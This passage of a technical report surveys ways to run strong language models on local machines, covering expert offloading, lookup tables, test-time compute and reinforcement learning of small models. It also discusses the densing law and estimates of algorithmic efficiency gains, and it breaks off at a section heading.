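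GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, has 744 billion parameters and uses about 40 billion of them for each token. At 4 bits per parameter, the machine has to store 372 GB but reads only about 20 GB per token. Mixture-of-experts models like this one also take less compute to train, which benefits the developer more than the user.

A mixture of experts mainly makes a model faster on a graphics card, where memory is scarce. Colibrì's documentation lists 105 tokens per second for a 35-billion-parameter Qwen 3.6 model, with 3 billion active parameters, on a card with 24 GB of memory. On machines with a lot of slower memory, the design makes much larger models practical, such as the 122-billion-parameter model on a MacBook Pro.

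### Leaving weights on the disk

If each token needs only a few experts, the others can stay in main memory or on the disk, which is called offloading. *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model* (Ferreira, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Colibrì ran GLM-5.2 this way with only 25 GB of memory. The model's 744 billion parameters take about 1.5 TB at 16 bits each, but the version on the disk was a 4-bit one of about 370 GB.

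The developer, who posts as vforno, explains in *Show HN* how Colibrì divides the model between main memory and disk. The roughly 17 billion parameters used for every token stay in memory, where they occupy 9.9 GB. The experts stay on disk. Each takes about 19 MB, and a token needs 8 of them in each of 75 layers, so the machine must fetch about 11 GB per token. Colibrì keeps recently used experts in spare memory in case later tokens need them. None of this changes which experts the router picks, so a machine with less memory gives the same answers more slowly.

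It is very slow. On the developer's laptop, GLM-5.2 produced 0.05 to 0.1 tokens per second before the cache had filled. At that rate, a 500-token answer takes between one and a half and three hours, and 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take more than a day. More fast memory helps a lot, and Colibrì's documentation lists these speeds for the same model:

| Machine | Speed (tokens/s) |
|---|---|
| Laptop with 25 GB of memory | 0.05–0.1 |
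| Desktop chip with 128 GB of memory | 1.83 |
| Six RTX 5090 cards holding all the experts | 9.0–9.2 |

Colibrì can run GLM-5.2, a very large open model, on an ordinary laptop, but only at a tenth of a token per second. That is too slow for a local model in the usual sense, though it could still suit a job that runs for days if nobody is waiting for the result.

Offloading to main memory is far more practical than offloading to disk. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 125 billion parameters in its main part, 6 billion of them active. On a desktop with 61 to 64 GB of memory and no separate graphics card, the 186 GB version generated about 2 tokens per second while streaming its experts from disk. A version with 2-bit experts fits across a 24 GB graphics card and 62 GB of main memory, and it generated about 56 tokens per second on such a machine. The two tests used different hardware, but the faster one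 avoided the delay of reading experts from disk.

That speed requires 2-bit weights, although very large models seem to tolerate them better than small ones do. Unsloth, which publishes compressed versions of open models, calls 4-bit versions of GLM-5.2 "generally lossless" and reports a top-1 accuracy of about 82 percent at 2 bits and 76 percent at 1 bit. Top-1 accuracy here appears to mean how often the compressed model ranks the same next token first as the original does. If so, the 2-bit version ranks a different token first nearly one time in five, though many of those differences may be between equally good words.

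### Lookup tables and Edge0-145B

Experts are awkward to keep on a disk because the software can't determine which ones a layer needs until the previous layer has finished. A lookup table avoids this problem. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has one with 51 billion parameters in addition to its main 125 billion. According to *Qwen3.8 Flash Next GGUF*, the table has 20 million entries for sequences of two or three tokens. That works out to about 2,550 numbers per entry, which matches the length of the model's hidden state. When one of these sequences appears in the text, the model fetches its entry and adds the information to what it already has.

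An entry in the lookup table takes about 5 KB at 16 bits, whereas GLM-5.2 needs 11 GB of experts for each token. The text alone determines which entry to fetch, so the software can start reading it before the model needs it. vLLM's *Qwen3.8 Flash Next* page says that the table can sit in main memory while the graphics card runs the rest of the model. Lookup tables can therefore add parameters without taking up graphics memory or requiring much data to be read for each token. These parameters are not equivalent to ordinary ones, because an entry cannot take the rest of the conversation into account. LMSYS says the entries represent common phrases and local patterns.

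Edge0-145B, released in November 2026, combines several of these ideas. Its developer, Edge0 (2026), claims that the 145-billion-parameter model runs on a laptop with a peak of 29 GB of memory and generates more than 80 tokens per second. About 10 billion parameters are active at each step. Groups of 64 experts share two large sets of weights, and each expert has only a small set of its own, so the model reuses weights across experts much as a looped model reuses them across passes. The graphics processor's memory holds the most frequently used experts, main memory holds an expert library of about 40 GB, and about 48 GB of vocabulary data stays on disk.

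The claimed speed is plausible. At 4 bits, 10 billion active parameters take 5 GB, which would limit a MacBook Pro with the M5 Max chip to about 123 tokens per second if every weight were already in memory. The memory figure is harder to understand. A MacBook's graphics processor and main processor use the same memory, so a 40 GB expert library alone would exceed the 29 GB peak. Edge0 also claims that its 35-billion-parameter model generates more than 37 tokens per second on an iPhone 18 Pro Max with about 2.5 GB of memory. At 4 bits, that model's weights would normally take 17.5 GB, so the phone would have to keep most of them in storage and fetch the weights for each token fast enough to sustain that speed.

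## Letting a small model compute longer on each answer

Looping, quantization and mixtures of experts change how a machine stores a model's weights or how often it reads them. A local user can also leave the weights unchanged and let the model generate more tokens before it gives its final answer. This extra inference compute takes more time but no extra memory for parameters, so it suits a machine whose memory is already full.

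### One long chain, many attempts, or a search

Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, separate three methods that researchers often treat as one.

The simplest method is a single long chain of written reasoning, like R1's. Spreading a calculation over thousands of tokens lets the model do work that is too long for one pass through its layers. But if the model misinterprets the problem early on, it must detect and correct the error itself later in the same chain.

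In repeated sampling, the model answers the same question many times. The software picks tokens at random according to the model's probabilities, so the attempts differ. A vote, a test or a second model then chooses among the finished answers. An error in one attempt does not affect the others, but the result depends heavily on how well the final answer is chosen.

Search methods choose among partial answers as the model writes them. In beam search, the model writes several possible first steps, a process reward model (a model trained to score single steps) rates them, and the software keeps the few with the highest scores. The model continues from those, repeating the cycle until an answer is complete. This wastes less computation on unpromising attempts, but a wrong score can eliminate the right approach near the start.

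### Why a right answer has to be recognisable

If each attempt is right with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

because (1 − p)^k is the chance that all of them fail.

| Chance that one attempt is right | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89.3% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
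| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave models up to 10,000 attempts per problem. The share of competitive programming problems that the 2-billion-parameter Gemma solved at least once rose from 0.02 percent with one attempt to 7.1 percent with 10,000. On MATH, a model with 160 million parameters went from 0.27 to 57 percent, though some of those successes are probably lucky guesses, since only the final answer counted. Models from the same family as this smaller model, with up to 12 billion parameters, solved none of the programming problems in 10,000 attempts.

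A user who gets 10,000 answers still has to find the right one. When Brown and colleagues went from 100 to 10,000 attempts per problem with Llama 3 8B on MATH, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9 to 98.4 percent. They then tried to pick the right answers with a majority vote and with a reward model, which scores whole answers. The largest improvement any of these methods showed from the hundredfold increase in attempts was from 40.5 to 41.4 percent of problems answered correctly.

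Voting stops helping on a problem when the model gives one particular wrong answer more often than the right one. If 30 percent of the attempts are right and the most common wrong answer comes up 20 percent of the time, a large enough vote will find the right answer. If that wrong answer comes up 40 percent of the time instead, adding votes only makes the wrong result more likely.

Programming and formal proofs are more promising, because software can run tests or check a proof. With such checks, repeated attempts by Llama 3 8B outperformed a single attempt by GPT-4o on both. But tests can miss errors, and *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that this limits what retrying can achieve. Suppose 20 percent of a model's programs are correct and pass the tests, while another 5 percent are wrong but also pass. A program that passes then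 has a 20/25, or 80 percent, chance of being correct, however many times the model tries. Retrying therefore can't bring the model level with a stronger one that is right 85 percent of the time on its first attempt.

Stroebl and colleagues let models retry until their programs passed HumanEval's ordinary tests, then checked those programs against a much more thorough set. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the first tests but failed the second. When a wrong program carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computation was free. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that some mathematical solutions also pass an automatic check but fail a human one. More sampling did not eliminate these false positives, which were more common on harder tests.

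### Small models against much larger ones

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early argument for replacing parameters with inference compute. The researchers tested two ways of using extra compute with one of Google's PaLM 2 models on 500 MATH problems. In one, a version of the model trained to revise its own answers did so repeatedly. In the other, a search for solutions was guided by scores for each step. They sorted the problems into five levels of difficulty by how often the model succeeded in 2,048 attempts, and chose the best settings for each level. This took as little as a quarter of the compute needed to sample many answers and keep the one with the highest score.

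They then compared the model with one that had about 14 times as many parameters and answered each question once. Both had the same total budget for training and use. Because a smaller model takes less compute to train, it has more left for answering. If the larger model has M times the parameters, the smaller one can multiply its compute per answer by

M + 3 × (M − 1) × D_train / D_use

D_train is the number of training tokens, and D_use is the number of tokens the model would generate over its lifetime with ordinary answers. With M = 14, the allowance is about 258 times the normal compute if D_use is 0.16 times D_train, and about 16 times if D_use is 22 times D_train.

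The small model generally did better on easy and medium questions, and when its compute allowance was large. On the hardest questions, extra inference compute helped very little, and the larger model was usually the better choice. Snell and colleagues also didn't count the computation for the 2,048 attempts they used to judge difficulty. For a laptop owner, waiting time matters more than the compute allowance. At 258 times the computation, a ten-second answer would take 43 minutes if the laptop made its attempts one after another.

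Later work found larger gains, but mostly on the same kind of task. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested different combinations of sampling, search and step-scoring models. The table gives some of its results. "Guided" means a step-scoring model helped choose the answer.

| Model | Method | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | guided | 75.6 | 30.0 |
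| Llama 3.1 405B | one attempt | 71.4 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | one attempt | 76.8 | 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | guided by a 7B model | 88.0 | 33.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | guided by a 72B model | 91.0 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled from R1 | one attempt | 92.4 | 63.3 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled from R1 | guided | 95.2 | 83.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | one attempt | 97.3 | 79.8 |

A 3-billion-parameter model beat one 135 times its size, though the larger model had only one attempt and could have used the same methods. On the harder AIME problems, training the 7-billion-parameter model to write long reasoning helped it far more than guidance from another model did. The best guiding model was ten times the size of the model it guided and takes 36 GB at 4 bits, too much for an RTX 5090.

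Liu and colleagues found that search worked better than sampling complete answers for small models, but worse for large ones. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) compared methods on eight open models of 7 to 235 billion parameters and found none that was always best. Findings differ on which models benefit from extra inference compute. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes earlier reports that small text models gain nothing from it, but found that among models that also read images, those with 2 to 8 billion parameters gained the most, although it made them worse at tasks that only required looking at a picture.

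### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Developers can also train a small model to use long reasoning well. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Model, Big Logic*, describe a common form of reinforcement learning, which works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one problem.
2. A program compares each answer with the known solution, or runs the code against tests. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0.
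3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread.
4. Training makes the tokens in answers with a positive result more likely and those in the others less likely.

If two answers out of eight are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets a score of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong or all eight are right, every score is zero and the model learns nothing.

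### VibeThinker

Xu and colleagues at Sina Weibo, a Chinese social media company, started with a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model from Alibaba and first trained it to imitate worked solutions. From this stage they picked the versions that were best at solving a problem in many different ways, and averaged their weights. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning, putting the most emphasis on problems it solved about half the time.

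All of this took about 3,900 GPU hours, or $7,800 at $2 an hour. By their figures, the same stages cost $294,000 for DeepSeek's R1. The $7,800 excludes what Alibaba spent on the original model.

| Test | Alibaba's 1.5B model | VibeThinker-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1 (671B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 6.7 | 80.3 | 79.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 4.3 | 74.4 | 70.0 |
| HMMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 0.6 | 50.4 | 41.7 |
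| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 0.0 | 55.9 | 65.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 16.4 | 46.7 | 71.5 |

VibeThinker-1.5B matched R1 in mathematics with less than 1/400 of the parameters. It came within ten points of R1 in programming but scored 25 points lower in science. Xu and colleagues suggest that small models may be inherently limited in broad knowledge.

Xu, Liu and colleagues described a much stronger successor in *VibeThinker-3B* (June 2026). They started from a 3-billion-parameter programming model and trained it in mathematics, then programming, then science. They then collected its best solutions and used them to train a single final version. At 4 bits, its weights take about 1.5 GB. The table compares it with an open model and Gemini 3 Pro, a frontier model from late 2025.

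| Test | VibeThinker-3B | DeepSeek V3.2 (671B) | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 94.3 | 94.2 | 91.7 |
| HMMT 2025 | 89.3 | 90.2 | 97.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 80.2 | 80.8 | 87.4 |
| OJBench (harder programming) | 38.6 | 48.4 | 58.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 70.2 | 82.4 | 91.9 |

All three models solve nearly all the AIME problems, so that test can't show which is best. Gemini 3 Pro is clearly ahead on the tests where scores have more room to differ, by 20 points on OJBench and nearly 22 on GPQA. VibeThinker-3B also got 123 of 128 programs right (96.1 percent) in recent LeetCode programming contests, compared with 86.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Contest problems are short and self-contained, so these results are weak evidence of how well it would work on a large program.

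Repeated sampling raised the mathematics scores further. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, listed five important claims from each solution, and then tried to confirm or refute them. A solution's weight in the vote was the share of its claims that survived, raised to the fifth power. One refuted claim cut the weight from 1 to 0.33, and two cut it to 0.08. The HMMT score rose from 89.3 to 95.4 percent, but the GPQA score rose only from 70.2 to 72.9 percent. Writing 32 solutions takes about as much arithmetic as writing one solution of the same length with a dense 96-billion-parameter model, not counting the checking.

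### Learning requires some success

If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, over 99 percent of groups of eight attempts will contain no right answer, so the model will hardly ever learn from that problem. Before each stage of reinforcement learning, Xu and colleagues removed the problems that the model never solved. Snell and colleagues found that extra attempts at answering time also rarely produce a right answer to the hardest questions.

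A small model that can't solve any problems on its own can get its first successes by imitating worked solutions. Alibaba's 1.5-billion-parameter model solved none of the LiveCodeBench problems, but VibeThinker-1.5B, which was built from it, solved more than half after learning from worked solutions and then from its own attempts. The worked solutions usually come from a larger model, so a small model trained this way usually still depends on a larger one.

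Reinforcement learning may also level off sooner in small models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites several works in which small models levelled off far below larger ones that had trained for longer, and calls this evidence suggestive but not conclusive. The VibeThinker models are the best counter-evidence, at least in mathematics, but they don't settle the matter because nobody gave a large model the same training to see where it would level off. The 3-billion-parameter version also beat the smaller one by 39 points on HMMT, which could reflect its size, its better training or both.

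### Long tasks and slow machines

Small errors add up when a task has many steps. If a model gets each step right 99 percent of the time and can't undo its mistakes, it completes a 100-step task about 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, it succeeds about 90 percent of the time. So a difference in accuracy that barely shows on a test of single steps can determine whether an agent is useful.

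Real agents can recover from some errors, and better software around the model can help. *The Leverage Ratio*, a blog post, cites a system that breaks a task into smaller ones and repairs only the parts that fail. With this system, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model beat a GPT-4 agent at online shopping and at household tasks in a text-based simulation. The share of invented actions fell from 43 to 12 percent. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so it is a weak standard for comparison.

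Repeated sampling also works on long tasks if there is a good test to check the results. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, a DeepSeek model's success rate on real software problems rose from 15.9 percent with one attempt to 56 percent with 250. But that model has 236 billion parameters, and each attempt was a full session of reading and editing code.

Longer reasoning can also fail because the model never reaches an answer. The blog post's author gave 20 mathematics problems to two Qwen models. The older model, with 8 billion parameters, solved them all, as did Claude Sonnet 4.6. The newer model, with 9 billion, wrote 3.6 times as many tokens and finished only 74 percent of its answers within a limit of 16,000 tokens. Taking four attempts, checking their claims and voting raised the newer model's score from 85 to 95 percent, or two more problems. Xu and colleagues gave VibeThinker-3B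 a slightly higher reward for shorter correct answers to discourage needless length.

Generating all these tokens takes time on local hardware. VibeThinker-1.5B's tests allowed up to 40,000 tokens per answer. At 4 bits, this model would take at least 4 minutes to generate that many on an iPhone 18 Pro. A dense 27-billion-parameter model would take at least 5 minutes on an RTX 5090, 15 on a MacBook Pro with the M5 Max and over 50 on a Mac mini with the M6.

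Running many attempts at once takes less time than these figures suggest. The processor can fetch each weight once and use it for all of them, so ten attempts take much less than ten times as long as one. Memory then limits how many can run at once, because each answer needs its own cache. For Llama 3 8B, a cache of 40,000 tokens takes over 5 GB, so an RTX 5090 has room for about five such answers at a time alongside the 4-bit weights.

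## How large the combined efficiency gains have been

Researchers have tried to measure the combined effect of efficiency techniques on small models, which tests of single techniques don't show. They have used two measures, the number of parameters a model needs to reach a given score and the training compute it needs to do so. A lower parameter count directly helps the owner of a local machine, while lower training compute helps the developer and benefits the owner only if the developer uses the saving to build better small models.

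### The densing law

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, introduced a measure called capability density:

density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters

The effective parameters are the number that a reference model would need to get the same score. MiniCPM-3-4B, for example, has 4 billion parameters and a density of about 3, so it performs like a reference model with about 12 billion. To turn scores into effective parameters, Xiao and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest, took four steps:

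1. They trained six sizes of reference model, from 5 million to 800 million parameters, on the same kind of text and measured each model's loss on worked answers to test questions.
2. They fitted a scaling law to these losses, with one penalty for size and another for data.
3. Most of the reference models scored no better than random guessing, so the researchers used stronger existing models to work out which score goes with which loss. The result is an S-shaped curve that flattens near the lowest and highest scores.
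4. For each model they wanted to rate, they read the two curves backwards. The score gave a loss, and the loss gave the size of the reference model that would reach it after training on 1 trillion tokens.

They rated 29 open models, all of them base models without later training as assistants. The scores came from five tests: MMLU (knowledge), BBH (reasoning), MATH, and the programming tests HumanEval and MBPP. Llama 1, which Meta released in February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while the best models of 2024 reached about 3. Xiao and colleagues then fitted a line to the highest density at each date:

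ln(ρ_max) = A × t + B

Here ρ_max is the highest density so far and t is the number of days since Llama 1. The fitted slope A is about 0.0073, so density doubles every ln 2 / 0.0073 ≈ 95 days. In the later version, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, the maximum density doubled about every 3.5 months between February 2023 and April 2025, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

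At that rate, a desktop computer would soon be able to run a model as capable as today's large ones. A model with 30 billion parameters needs 33 times the density of a trillion-parameter model to match it. That is about five doublings, which would take 18 months if the trend holds.

It could take less time, because very large models tend to be less dense than the best small ones. Llama 3.1 405B was among the strongest open models of 2024 but did not have the highest density. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to developers rarely having enough compute and text to train such large models fully. If the trillion-parameter model had only a quarter of the highest density at the time, a 30-billion-parameter model could match it after about three more doublings in density, or 11 months.

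Xiao and colleagues also combine their law with progress in hardware. Computing power per dollar doubles about every 2.1 years, so they expect the effective size of the largest model that runs on a chip of a given price to double every 88 days. This is too optimistic for local machines, because they run out of memory before computing power, and memory can stay flat from one generation to the next, as it did with the iPhone 18 Pro.

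### How much the doubling time depends on the test

The same calculation works for any two models of different sizes with similar scores. The table applies it to Xiao and colleagues' example, in which MiniCPM-1-2.4B matched the older Mistral 7B, and to several comparisons from earlier sections. The last column shows how long it would take at each rate to get from a trillion parameters to 30 billion.

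| Comparison | Reduction in parameters | Time between models | Doubling time | From a trillion to 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Densing law, five tests | – | – | 3.5 months | 18 months |
| Mistral 7B and MiniCPM 2.4B | 2.9-fold | 4 months | 2.6 months | 13 months |
| GPT-4o's score on HumanEval, by Tunguz's count | 450-fold | 23 months | 2.6 months | 13 months |
| DeepSeek-R1 and VibeThinker-3B on GPQA Diamond | 224-fold | 17 months | 2.2 months | 11 months |
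| Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B on MMLU | 1.75-fold | 7 months | 8.7 months | 44 months |

Single pairs of models are weak evidence for a trend, but they suggest that progress varies by task. It looks fastest on programming and on science questions that reward long reasoning. It looks slowest on MMLU, which depends more on recall, and the newer Qwen model scored slightly lower there than the older one. Recall of obscure facts does not seem to follow the densing law at all.

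The comparison with R1 also depends on how one counts parameters. Counting only R1's 37 billion active parameters lowers the reduction to 12-fold and raises the doubling time to 4.7 months. Both models also write long reasoning before they answer, which the densing law does not account for. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a future version should compare models by the computation they use per answer instead of by parameter count.

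### What the fitted trend leaves out

The law describes the best model at each date, so it is more optimistic than a trend through typical models. It is also sensitive to errors in the scores. If a test score is partly luck, the highest of 50 scores will usually be higher than the highest of 10, even if the models are equally good. The number of open models has grown quickly, and that alone would push the trend line up. Models tuned to well-known benchmarks are also more likely to end up on the line. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that some developers optimise too heavily for benchmarks and that test questions may have leaked into training text.

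Under the density formula, small improvements produce large increases in effective parameters. If the size penalty falls with the 0.34 power of the parameter count, as in Hoffmann and colleagues' fit, reducing that penalty by 21 percent doubles the effective parameters, and halving it raises them nearly eightfold. Density can therefore rise exponentially while what the model can do improves modestly and fairly steadily.

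The formula eventually breaks down because the reference models train on only 1 trillion tokens. Even an infinitely large reference model would have some loss from limited data, and a model with a lower loss than that has no effective size. Near that limit, effective sizes become implausibly large. With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, a model with 27 billion parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens has a loss 0.181 above the floor, compared with 0.179 for an infinitely large reference model, so its effective size would be several quadrillion parameters. Xiao and colleagues fitted their own constants, so the formula may break down at a different point, but densities for models trained on tens of trillions of tokens need careful checking.

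More training text is also a main reason for the trend. Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the rise in density to more and better text. Meta trained Llama 1 on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, and Alibaba later trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion. Increasing the amount of text from Qwen3's level by the same factor as from Llama 1 to Qwen3 would take over 900 trillion tokens, and the size penalty would remain. Better text, synthetic examples and new methods may keep density rising, but the gains from adding more text should shrink.

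The pace has changed before. On MMLU, the fitted slope rose from about 0.0048 before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 to 0.0073 afterwards, so the doubling time fell from 144 days to 95. Xiao and colleagues attribute the change to larger investments and better open models. They expect the law to hold for a considerable time because investment will continue, but continued investment is a reason to expect more research, not any particular rate of success.

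Xiao and colleagues' results on compression are less encouraging for local models. They compared five models with the larger ones that developers had pruned or distilled to make them. Pruning removes the less important parts of a network. Gemma 2 9B was denser than the model it came from, but the other four, including Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, were less dense. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the developers did not train the compressed models for long enough. A less dense model can still be more useful on a phone because it fits, but compression has not reliably increased ability per parameter.

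### Training compute for the same performance

The usual measure of training efficiency is the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much training compute an old method needs to match a new one. If the old method takes 9 × 10²⁰ operations to reach a given loss and the new one takes 3 × 10²⁰, the gain is 3. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) write the gain as a function f(C), because it may depend on the amount of compute. A model trained with compute C using the old method performs as well as one trained with C / f(C) using the new method.

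Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues made the best-known historical estimate in 2024. They analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and concluded that methods had become about 22,000 times more efficient, improving by a factor of 2.8 each year. Whitfill later argued that this total may be about ten times too high, because compute and measured efficiency rose together in the data.

Newer estimates are higher, partly because they cover more than pre-training, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Ho and colleagues published in December 2025, puts the gain at about sixfold a year. It places models on one capability scale even if they took different tests. As Epoch AI explains, the researchers then use the scores and data on training compute to estimate statistically how much of the improvement came from compute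 and how much from better software.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) collect two more estimates for the whole training process, by Whitfill and colleagues (2025) and Ho (2026). They also note that the compute needed to reach GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Compute needed halves every |
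|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, at 10¹⁶ operations | Pre-training | 1.3 | 28 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, with compute growing | Pre-training | 2.1 | 11 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training | 2.8 | 8 months |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Whole process | 3.5 | 7 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Capability index | 6 | 5 months |
| Ho, 2026 | Whole process | 10 | 4 months |
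| MIRI post on catch-up progress | Reaching a known capability | 60 | 2 months |

These estimates can't simply be averaged. The MIRI figure measures how little compute developers need to reproduce a capability level that someone else has already reached, so it includes the benefit of copying. The estimates since 2024 also rely on guesses about training compute, which companies seldom disclose.

A doubling time of 3.5 months means that density rises nearly elevenfold a year, faster than most of these estimates of training efficiency. Density can rise faster because a developer can increase it just by using more training compute. The over-trained 7-billion-parameter model that matched Chinchilla in the earlier example has ten times Chinchilla's density but takes 2.8 times the training compute. It is a great advance for a laptop owner, even though it is less efficient for the developer to train.

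### Why the gains do not fully multiply

The optimistic argument assumes that savings from different techniques multiply. Gundlach and colleagues tested this for training methods with ablation experiments on a small transformer. They reversed one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a fixed loss. The improvements included newer activation functions, ways of encoding the order of the tokens, and optimisers, which calculate how to adjust the weights. Most of them reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2.

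The separate efficiency gains over an LSTM, the type of network that led language modelling before the transformer, multiply to a factor of 21.7. When Gundlach and colleagues tested all the changes together, the gain was only 7.9. Forethought gives a breakdown from an earlier version of the paper, in which the changes made to transformers since 2017 multiply to 3.5 but gave only 1.3 together. The switch from LSTM to transformer accounts for the remaining factor of about 6 in both the 21.7 and the 7.9, so almost all the overlap was among the smaller refinements.

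*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports a larger combined gain from a similar experiment, a factor of about 3.5 from three improvements on a model with 165 million parameters. This is still much smaller than the factor of 10 to 50 that Josephson attributes to the transformer at large scale.

These experiments tested changes to training, where several refinements may solve the same problem, such as unstable learning. They provide little evidence about combinations such as looping and quantization, which save memory in different ways and whose savings multiplied almost fully in the Hyperloop experiments. For training methods, though, multiplying ten published gains, each measured against a weak baseline, will probably give a total far larger than a developer could achieve.

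### Gains that grow with compute

The refinements explain little of the 22,000-fold gain. Even after adding estimates from other research for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixtures of experts, Gundlach and colleagues could account for only a 76-fold gain at small scale. They therefore tested whether some improvements become more valuable as training compute grows.

The experiments covered transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. The part of the loss above the floor fell in proportion to compute raised to the power of −0.093 for modern transformers and −0.067 for LSTMs. A tenfold increase in compute thus removes about 19 percent of this loss from a transformer and 14 percent from an LSTM. An LSTM needs about 24 times as much compute to match the proportional reduction a transformer gets from 10 times as much, so the transformer's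 compute advantage grows 2.4-fold. Within the experiments, this advantage rose from about 8-fold to 29-fold.

A transformer without the refinements made since 2017 had a scaling exponent of 0.089, close to that of a modern transformer. Those refinements therefore give roughly the same efficiency gain at any scale, while the gain from the transformer itself depends on scale.

The other scale-dependent gain in the paper comes from dividing compute better between model size and training text. Before Hoffmann and colleagues' work, developers followed Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 advice to put most additional compute into larger models. The two sets of advice give similar results at moderate scale, but following the older advice wastes more and more compute as training runs grow.

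Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these trends to 1.3 × 10²² operations, which they take as the compute of a notable model in 2023:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 |
| Better balance between parameters and text | 3.7 |
| All other changes, including mixtures of experts | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply. Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000 is still 6.5 times larger than this total. Better data, better tokenisers, many small improvements or errors in the extrapolation could explain the difference.

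The 2023 figure is extrapolated to about 65,000 times the compute of the largest transformer in the experiments, which took about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations to train by the 6ND formula. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860 with the curves anchored to the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations, and from 17 to over 2 million without the anchor. Scale-dependent changes made up most of the total in every case, so that conclusion is much firmer than the estimate of 3,360.

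The result also shows that a fast yearly rate of improvement over an old method doesn't imply improvement over current models. If developers stopped inventing new methods and just trained ever larger mixtures of experts, their methods would appear to improve by 63 percent a year compared with LSTMs, because the transformer's advantage would keep growing. The rate would be zero compared with ordinary transformers if mixtures of experts give a constant twofold gain, as Gundlach and colleagues assume.

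### Fixed and growing training budgets

Forethought used the earlier version of the paper to separate the effect of better methods from that of larger training runs. With compute growing as it did, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling every 7 months. For a developer limited to 10¹⁸ operations throughout, it rose only 155-fold, doubling every 13 months. Most of that 155-fold gain came from the switch to transformers, so a developer who already had transformers in 2017 and never got more compute would have gained far less.

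Efficiency gains may depend more on scale than Gundlach and colleagues assume. Forethought cites two papers in which the advantage of mixtures of experts over ordinary models grows with compute. *Towards Greater Leverage* estimates a 7-fold gain at 10²² operations, and *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts* estimates a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. Both estimates are well above the constant factor of 2. Replacing that 2 with 7 would raise the total from 3,360 to nearly 12,000 and explain about half of the remaining gap to Ho and colleagues' estimate.

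Some gains shrink as compute grows. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which found that removing poor text helps at small scale, but that at large scale it is best not to filter at all. Such improvements favour developers with small budgets but have received less attention than the large gains at the frontier.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that scale-dependence inflates estimates of efficiency gains less when they cover a short period. In a hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The old methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so the gain appears to be about 3.3-fold. If the company instead tries the new methods at 2025's compute, the old ones need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match the result, and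 the gain is 2.5-fold. The gap between the two figures is modest because compute only tripled, but it becomes very large over a decade in which compute grew many thousandfold. Recent yearly estimates may therefore be closer than the historical totals to what a developer with a fixed budget gains.

### Small models with large training budgets

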